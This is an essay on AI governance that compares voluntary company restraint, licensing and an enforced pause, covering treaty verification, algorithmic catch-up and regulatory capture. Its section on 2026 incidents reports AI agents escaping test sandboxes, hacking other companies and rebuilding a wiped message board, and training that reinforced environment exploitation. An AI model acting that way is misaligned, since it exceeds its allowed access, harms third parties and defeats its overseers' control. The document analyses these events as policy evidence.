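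*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which the company pauses because it has a lead and loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day. The figure is a guess, but at that rate the firm in the earlier example, with its expected loss of $10 billion, would pause for at most five days to remove the risk. Society would gain from a pause as long as fifty days, and probably longer, because much of the value the firm lost would go to its rivals.

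### The incidents of 2026

A company can't restrain itself if it doesn't notice that something is wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. By then, OpenAI's escaped agents had already broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

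OpenAI's training may have contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their environment, and that the company's investigation found evidence that training had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's training decisions but still had to clean up its systems, a small example of an externality.

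OpenAI then accepted some scrutiny and some delay. It published its findings on 26 August, the same day as reports from two independent research firms, according to Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes how the company had also paused a model before release after a separate escape.

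Other companies then made disclosures too. Anthropic found its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic gave METR, which evaluates AI models, at least eight weeks to investigate and let Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies.

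Disclosure therefore spread within weeks without a law requiring it, which is real evidence for self-regulation. But it came after the damage was done, and it was a fairly small sacrifice compared with a pause. Once OpenAI's breach was public, a company that hid a similar one also risked a worse scandal if the victim found out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one more incident, which the UK AI Security Institute found while testing an Anthropic model. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

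Some employees decided that their companies weren't careful enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the labs were "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

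Both men knew leading companies from the inside and gave up jobs there, so their warnings deserve some weight. Colleagues with similar knowledge stayed, but not always because they were less worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

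### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards, which he calls the "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

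Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of AI companies restraining themselves. Anthropic promised to admit them, and OpenAI made the same promise within days, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, though he later signed the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors. So rivals copy some practices. But admitting evaluators requires little of a company beyond providing desks and laptops and accepting some risk of leaks, unless the evaluators find a problem and the company acts on it.

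Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary evaluators working inside AI companies would remain independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply to join them. Supervisors who work inside banks have legal authority, which voluntary evaluators would lack. Karpf compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

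Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They are more hopeful about where voluntary steps might lead. Almost all of the fifty older ways of keeping powerful people in check that they studied, from referees to second signatures, began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision also began by agreement, and legislators later made it binding. This gives some support to Amodei's approach, but the study covers only checks that people went on to use, so it can't show how many other voluntary rules failed.

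Anthropic seems to be giving up more by delaying training until at least January. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, which has delayed some launches. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work. If Anthropic leads the next American company by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead.

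Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic is sacrificing by pausing. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which posted the announcement on LessWrong, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of training and would use the time and computers for the next stage of its normal work. Another replied that someone would probably expose such a public deception. Anthropic had made its stock market debut less than two weeks before the announcement, as Lotz notes, so it now has shareholders who can sell if they dislike the delay. It is also too early to know whether rivals will pause. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited the recent jump in its Gemini models to AI that helps to improve itself.

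### Leaded petrol

AI companies also produce much of the evidence about how dangerous their models are. Williams and Freund point out that under Anthropic's new policy, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. The history of leaded petrol shows that relying on companies for evidence about the dangers of their own products can lead to serious harm.

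In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The next year, five workers who handled the compound at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died, and more than thirty others went to hospital. General Motors was already paying the federal Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust fumes, under a contract that let the compound's maker approve the findings before publication.

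The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, owned by General Motors and Standard Oil, voluntarily suspended sales of its leaded gasoline additive in May 1925. A government committee examined 252 men over about seven months and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed that year. The committee had also warned that slower harm might appear later and asked for publicly funded research, but Congress never funded it.

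For about four decades after that, Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, dominated research on the subject from an industry-funded laboratory in Cincinnati. Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless below a certain level. He put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed, as the environmental scientist Jerome Nriagu showed in a 1998 article. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead.

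In 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency issued rules to reduce lead in petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after it went on sale. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered Americans' IQs by a total of 824 million points, or between two and three points per person.

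The companies did make their factories much safer after 1925. Deaths there had been sudden and easy to trace, whereas the damage to the public was slow and hard to prove. AI companies have a similar incentive to fix faults that customers notice before addressing dangers that nobody can yet measure. The government also failed by leaving the research to the industry for decades.

Outsiders have better access to AI than they had to Kehoe's laboratory, since anyone can test a model that is on sale. But they can't test a model that a company uses only internally, and some of the OpenAI agents that escaped were running on such a model. People eventually corrected the mistake over lead because they were still around to study the damage, but they might not be after the worst kind of AI catastrophe.

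### Evidence that would settle the question

Voluntary restraint would look much more convincing if a company made a large sacrifice that outsiders could confirm. For example, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could check whether a delay had left chips idle or only changed the order of the work. Rivals would also need to match the delay within months, without a law requiring it, and the company would need to keep its promise when breaking it was most tempting, such as just after a competitor had released a better model.

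Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask each company to name the person who can stop a training run, and to show that someone has used or tested that power. They would also count how many decisions changed after someone objected. This count is a better measure than the number of stops, because a company may never stop anything either because its models are safe or because its staff are afraid to object.

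If companies keep making exceptions once restraint hurts their business, that would be evidence for licensing or a pause. Anthropic revised its February policy three times by the end of May. The revisions show how easily a company can change a promise that only it enforces, though they don't prove that Anthropic was loosening its rules. Anthropic has said it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it extends the delay while a rival pulls ahead, Amodei's case will be much stronger.

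## Whether a pause could be enforced, and for how long

Companies that won't stop voluntarily may stop if the law requires it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could enforce a pause on its own territory if it made a sincere effort, since governments already ban some research on chemical and biological weapons. But no government can give orders to a rival, so a pause between rivals lasts only as long as each prefers it to the alternatives.

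### What each side expects of the other

Carlsmith's example of two rival countries is a stag hunt because each wants to hold back if the other does. It might not be a stag hunt if the risks of extinction were lower. The table below starts with his risks and uses the same invented values as before (1 for a world your country shapes, 0.4 for one the rival shapes, 0.7 for a mixed world and 0 for extinction). It also assumes that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

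| Risk if you build first, if the rival does, and if neither rushes | Both hold back | You rush alone | Both rush | You alone hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60%, 10% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 20%, 30%, 10% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| No risk at all | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In the first row, a country does better to hold back if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will. Neither side gains by cheating, so inspections only have to reassure each that the other is holding back. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here, because a country that assumes its rival will rush has a reason to rush too.

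The second row is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would rather hold back together than race, but each would do better by racing while the other holds back. Trust doesn't solve this, because a country gains most by cheating a rival that trusts it. An agreement works only if cheating is caught often enough that neither country expects to gain from it.

A government that sees no risk gets 0.70 whether both countries race or both hold back, and holding back also delays the benefits of AI. It has no reason to sign, and if it did sign, it would have a strong incentive to cheat. One such government is enough to break the arrangement, because even a rival that fully believes in the danger would know the other country was going to rush and would do better by rushing too (0.33 against 0.16).

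It is hard to tell from recent talks between the American and Chinese governments how dangerous they think AI is. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes the result more modestly, as a continuing dialogue and a plan to discuss how to notify each other of incidents. Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

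Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same article reports that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand. Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

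None of these agreements limits the building of more capable models, so two countries could keep a human in charge of every missile and still train whatever they like. A channel for reporting incidents would be more useful to a future pause, because officials would need a way to raise suspicions of cheating before they led to a crisis. But Trump's rejection of global rules suggests that the present American government wouldn't sign a pause. Xi's appeal is only weak evidence that China would, since a country that is behind gives up less by slowing down.

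### What inspectors can see

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what governments would have to monitor if they agreed to a pause. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wrote the draft treaty, and he assumes rules similar to the treaty's.

Chips are easiest to track before anyone buys them, because few factories make advanced ones, and those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and the machines that print the circuits. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. Barnett thinks this is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

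Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add only 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). A rival could check the declarations against satellite images, electricity supplies and sales records. The other 1% could still be enough to train a frontier model, if someone gathered the chips together or found a way to train one model across many small sites. In the Plan A scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100s by 2029, and 1% of that is 2 million. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

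In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls. Their middle estimate was 140,000. That uncertainty is as worrying as the total, because an inspector who doesn't know roughly how many chips are missing can't assure a rival that none of them are training a model. Smuggled chips leave few of the records investigators normally follow. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to open their military data centres to inspectors.

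Inside a data centre, inspectors have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Engineers have prototypes of devices for this, but Barnett thinks they aren't yet robust against a state that tries to deceive them. If neither side trusted the devices, each could switch off its chips and let the other confirm that they had no power. That would work, but it would also shut down the AI services that people already use, making a pause far more expensive.

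Research on methods is the hardest part of a pause to check, because it doesn't need a conspicuous building. Carlsmith thinks the United States might become confident that China had no new data centres, but much less confident that China had no secret research programme using chips that inspectors had missed. Few people can do such research, so a government that recruited the best of them for a secret project would find it hard to hide their disappearance. But if AI systems did the research instead, there would be no disappearances to notice. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, which praises the plan as the best anyone has published, also identifies conduct, rather than technology, as its weakest part.

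### How quickly a small project could catch up

A secret project with few chips can still catch up with a frozen frontier if its methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a project with a share s of the frontier's compute catches up after

h × log₂(1 / s) months

Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months. A project with 10% of the frontier's compute needs 3.3 halvings, which take about 27 months. A project with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. The estimate's margin of error runs from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the first project could take from 17 to 47 months.

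More recent estimates mostly show faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold reduction each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold, though he says his guess could change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly later developers match a capability others have already reached, which is what a secret project would be doing.

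| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to halve | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2× | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
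| MIRI's highest figure | 60× | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

If Ho's newer guess is right, a project with a tenth of the frontier's compute needs one year instead of more than two. But all these figures come from an industry that was free to publish and was buying more chips every year. A pause would slow research, probably by a lot.

Some of the best methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. In training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer needed about a sixth as much compute for the same result. In runs thirty times larger, it needed only about a twenty-sixth. Much of what looks like steady progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that became more useful as companies bought more chips. *The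 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless compute grows too.

Small projects would also struggle to discover such methods. A University of Chicago team found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, that the largest past advances had taken a great deal of compute to develop and test. These findings are encouraging for enforcement because they mean that limits on chips also limit research, but they aren't conclusive. The Transformer comparison relied on training runs far smaller than modern ones, and Epoch AI thinks that much recent progress came from better training data, which may depend less on scale.

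A secret project could also train its own model to imitate those still on sale during a pause, a technique called distillation. In an early example, engineers trained a small model that kept 97% of a larger one's abilities using about 3% of the compute. Distillation is much better for matching an existing model than for surpassing it.

AI could also speed up the research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates AI research with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency improves. However, the simulations leave out the compute needed for experiments and training, which are the uses inspectors would restrict.

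If a pause slowed progress in methods to a third of its speed, every catch-up time in the table would triple. The project with 10% of the compute would then need three years to catch up, based on Epoch AI's figure. Catching up wouldn't be a disaster in itself, because the frozen models are already in use and people have survived them. The danger would grow as the project went on to build something more capable than anyone else was allowed to have. Rivals might abandon the agreement as soon as they thought they were about to lose their lead.

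### The agreement's clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rivals would keep an agreement to pause, given that each could cheat. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes much of his scenario from the AI Futures Project.

One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Let a be the speed of the follower's own research, G the gap between them, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops and the other speeds stay constant, the follower catches up in

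T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

If diffusion closes 13.4% of the gap each month and at first contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, the follower catches up after T = ln(5)/0.134, or 12 months. That is twice the original six-month lag, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In Gan's scenario, a leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead.

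If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep buying chips, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. If it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to overtake the paused leader. If it started after a year of compliance, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Gan calls this time the response window, because the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

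Each country compares four outcomes. In Gan's base case, an agreement that both sides keep is worth 2.5, an open race is worth 1.0, cheating without being caught is worth 3.2, and waiting while the rival cheats is worth 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the second row of the earlier table. A cheat who gets caught in time ends up in the open race. If P is the chance of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

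P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires P to be at least 32%. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every cheat. But they have to reach that 32% within the response window, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and monitoring costs money. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing and won't spend more than that on inspectors. With Gan's figure for the price of monitoring, the cost reaches 1.5 when the window shrinks to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, both countries prefer to race.

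| Assumption | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Verified commitment by both to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month after an alarm | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

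Shared safety research helps because it makes the agreement safer, and so more valuable to both sides, without helping a side that cheats. The figure for cheaper monitoring is slightly misleading, because if monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would survive more or less to the end of Gan's proposed 36-month pause. After month 31.8, too little time remains for a cheat to overtake the other side before the planned restart.

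Plan A's pause lasts five years. Gan's equations imply that in a pause that long, even half-price monitoring would become too expensive after about three years. The AI Futures Project has some answers to this. Each country could build new data centres where its rival could destroy them, and let the rival hold switches that disable its new chips, so that a country that cheated couldn't count on keeping its compute. The scenario also relies on new inventions, such as dependable lie detectors, to make secret projects easier to find. These measures address the right problems, but some of the technology they need doesn't exist yet.

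All the dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. He says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Some of his choices make the agreement look too fragile. He assumes that compute quadruples each year, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. With that slower growth, his equations give roughly month 25 instead of month 18.9. However, Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so Gan's assumption may be about right if agents do most of the research. He also assumes that a cheat who overtakes the paused leader gains a decisive advantage. Yet in his simulation, a leader that keeps to the pause for all 36 months and then restarts still reaches the most advanced stage first.

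Other choices make the agreement look too sturdy. In the base case, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but Gan also tried the 80% risk used in the rest of his scenario. At that risk, a country that discovered cheating would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When he lowered the risk to 28%, the agreement was worth so little that it collapsed almost immediately.

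A pause becomes harder to keep while unused compute builds up, and this general point is more reliable than any of these dates. In Gan's model, a treaty that limited chip production as well as chip use would slow the buildup, and one that stopped the growth of compute altogether would end it. Carlsmith reaches a similar view without a formal model. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-threatening AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades, mainly because of progress in methods.

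### Losing the means to stop

Governments can wait to decide whether to pause AI development, but by then they may have lost the ability to stop it. Barnett lists fifteen developments that would weaken that ability and sorts them by how easily they could be reversed. A government that refuses inspections today might accept them after an election or a scare. Recovering chips scattered around the world would be harder, and so would ending an economy's dependence on ever-better AI. Better training methods are almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget them. If methods improved until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, controlling compute would be pointless.

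Barnett thinks the worst mistake would be to train a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, or help to build another that would, even if its developer never released it. Running such a model might take only a few chips, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres. Deleting the model wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines.

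This gives governments a strong reason to stop before such a model exists, but they may not recognise when to do so. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or reliably measure whether a model could set off runaway AI research. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. That doesn't follow for a pause itself, because the same uncertainty means they might stop years too soon and do harm for no benefit. The case for acting early is much clearer for the cheap preparations he recommends, such as recording where chips are, fitting new ones with devices that report their location, renting compute to small customers instead of selling them chips, and funding research on monitoring. These would also help a licensing office, so a government could start on them before choosing between licensing and a pause.

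He recommends keeping chip-making in few hands, partly by restricting exports of the machines that make chips, but those restrictions may eventually have the opposite effect. They slow China's chip industry for now while giving China a strong reason to develop its own machines. If China succeeded, inspectors would have a second supply chain to watch, in the country where the United States would most want to watch it.

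### Where the work would go

Leakage takes different forms under the three policies. If only the United States paused, Chinese companies could carry on openly. American companies would find it hard to move abroad, because most AI chips are in American data centres and the government could block their export. The biggest leak would therefore be to existing foreign rivals.

If China and the United States both paused, AI development could continue only in secret or in other countries. Few other countries have enough chips to matter today, but their number is growing. At first, a pause by both powers should therefore let much less development continue than a pause by one, but that amount should grow over time. *A short summary of AI 2040* likewise argues that a permanent pause would eventually give some secret project time to succeed.

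Licensing gives companies less reason to evade the rules, because a company that meets the standard can sell its product legally. Work can still leak into models just below the size that requires a licence, or into any kind of model that the law exempts. And licensing in one country does nothing about a rival abroad. Gan's simulations show how much that could matter. They give the chance of catastrophe when the follower races at full speed, except where both countries pause:

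| Policy | If the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader keeps its monthly risk under a limit | 97% | 99% |
| Leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |

The percentages are as speculative as the rest of the scenario, which assumes a 75% risk if a single country develops AI at full speed. Comparing the policies is still informative. A licensing office that holds back each model until its estimated risk is acceptable would work rather like the monthly limit. In Gan's scenario, such a limit makes the leader's own AI safer but the world more dangerous, because nearly all the delay comes late, when AI is most powerful, and the reckless follower has time to catch up. Spreading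 the delay over the whole period works much better. A country that licensed frontier models while its rival raced might therefore do well to combine licences with the steady pacing that Amodei wants.

The second column weakens the case for a one-country pause. A 12-month pause looks excellent if the leader, having finished first, can use its AI to make the follower's harmless. If it can't, the pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. Even a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79% risk in that case, because the follower does less safety research and eventually builds its own dangerous system. Gan finds that if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, the risk when the leader takes its longest possible pause alone falls from 94% to 62%. So the United States might gain more by sharing its safety methods with China than by extending its own pause for a few months.

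A joint licensing system would cover both rivals, but it would create a new way for secrets to leak. An American company might have to show the examiners its most valuable methods to prove that its next model was safe. If some of the examiners were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, Washington would assume that Beijing would soon have those methods, and Beijing would have the same fear about Americans. Carlsmith points out that any secret project could also use the leaked methods, which would shorten the time the restrictions worked. A simple halt avoids this problem until one of the governments wants to start again, because until then nobody has to prove that a new model is safe.

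## Regulatory capture and political misuse of power

If a rule can stop a company from training a frontier model, influence over the officials in charge of it is very valuable. Companies might use that influence to shut out competitors or to escape the rule themselves. Politicians might use the rule to punish companies that annoy them, and inspections meant for AI companies could turn into surveillance of the public.

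### How an industry captures its regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. A few firms share the gains from such a rule, while its costs are spread across many people. Suppose a rule that keeps new AI companies out of the market raises the price of chatbots by $5 a year for 200 million users. Together, the users lose $1 billion a year, and five established companies gain $200 million each. Each company can afford a large team of lobbyists, but for a user, an afternoon spent reading the bill would take time worth more than the $5 at stake.

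Officials also depend on the industry for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture, because policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies for help. This does not require corruption, because an official who hears every week from engineers at the leading companies, and seldom from anyone else, will probably come to see AI much as they do.

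Staff also move between companies and the bodies that oversee them. Karpf expects evaluators to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. People who want stricter rules have ties to the companies too. Constantin reports that Hendrycks had advised several of them on safety until a few hours before he called for a pause. Such ties don't always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been more aggressive in enforcing the law, perhaps to impress future employers.

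In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added to the theory an alliance between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they removed legal competition on Sundays. Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), with safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from licensing as the bootleggers. Yandle's theory helps to explain why a rule passes, but the campaigners' reasons for supporting it may still be sound.

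### Proving capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out what an accuser must do to support a charge of capture. The accuser must say which policy would serve the public and defend that view against objections. They must then show that actual policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift. People often allege capture on weaker grounds, merely because an industry likes a rule.

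Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the regulation. They also describe corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that restrain it instead of creating rules that keep competitors out.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful test case for AI because the regulator relied on the manufacturer's own experts. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency but are paid by the company. Boeing gave the MAX a program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on a single sensor, but key FAA officials didn't know how much it had changed. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings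 triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

A 2020 report from the House transportation committee found that some of Boeing's delegated employees knew about problems and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded had perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

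This evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard. One popular piece of it, Boeing's lobbying for a law that expanded delegation, doesn't fit because Congress passed the law in October 2018, after the FAA had approved the MAX in 2017. Flying on American airlines remained extremely safe, so the capture was probably weak. Abolishing aircraft certification would have been a terrible response.

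After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the aircraft. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, and most other countries followed before the United States did. A single world authority for AI would have no foreign counterpart to expose its mistakes. Private testers chosen and paid by AI companies would be in much the same position as the Boeing employees to whom the FAA delegated certification work.

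### What companies could gain from each regime

Licensing can protect established companies by being expensive. If an application costs $50 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the application, while a company with $100 million spends half. Exempting smaller models helps, but a startup still has to pay when it tries to catch up with the leaders.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked Congress in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models. But in Europe, the company urged regulators to interpret the rules for high-risk systems narrowly, in a white paper that *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives as an example of possible capture. OpenAI could have sincerely wanted strict rules for future models and light ones for its current products, but that combination would also have suited it commercially.

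*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, and that pressure on a central AI regulator will probably come from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry. A licensing office set up to prevent catastrophes could therefore end up protecting professions such as accounting from AI competition. A legal mandate limited to a few specific dangers, such as the four in Amodei's June proposal, would make this harder.

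Whether a pause protects the leading AI developers depends on what it prohibits. If Hendrycks's pause stopped only the very largest training runs, competitors could still catch up with the best existing models, and prices would probably fall. Scher and colleagues' treaty would protect the leaders more, because it would let people keep using existing models but forbid anyone to train a new one nearly as large. Owners of the best models would then resemble the owners of New York taxi licences. The city capped the number of licences in 1937, and by 2014 they sold for more than $1 million each. Governments could tax the extra profits or limit prices, but either would require more officials and lead to more lobbying.

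Companies could also profit from a pause through exemptions. Hendrycks would exempt narrow models, so every company would have a reason to describe its next model as narrow. Environmental law shows how exemptions can make a law work against its purpose. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 makes federal agencies study a project's effects before they approve it. These reviews have delayed many wind and solar farms, but in 2005 Congress let some oil and gas wells skip the detailed review.

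An exemption for the armed forces would be the most dangerous. After the Second World War the United States put nuclear technology under strict government control, and its own arsenal grew from 9 warheads in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967. A pause that bound companies but not the Pentagon could similarly move frontier AI into secret military programmes, where outsiders would know even less about it.

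Companies can also use their influence to avoid regulation. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts mainly feared that it would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favor some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 worried about the industry's influence on academic research. These interviews are good evidence of how companies try to influence policy, but not of how often they succeed.

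AI companies and investors have also become large political donors. Leading the Future, a political group funded mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates friendly to the industry. It first targeted Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Companies are therefore funding both sides, but the opponents of strict rules started with about six times as much money.

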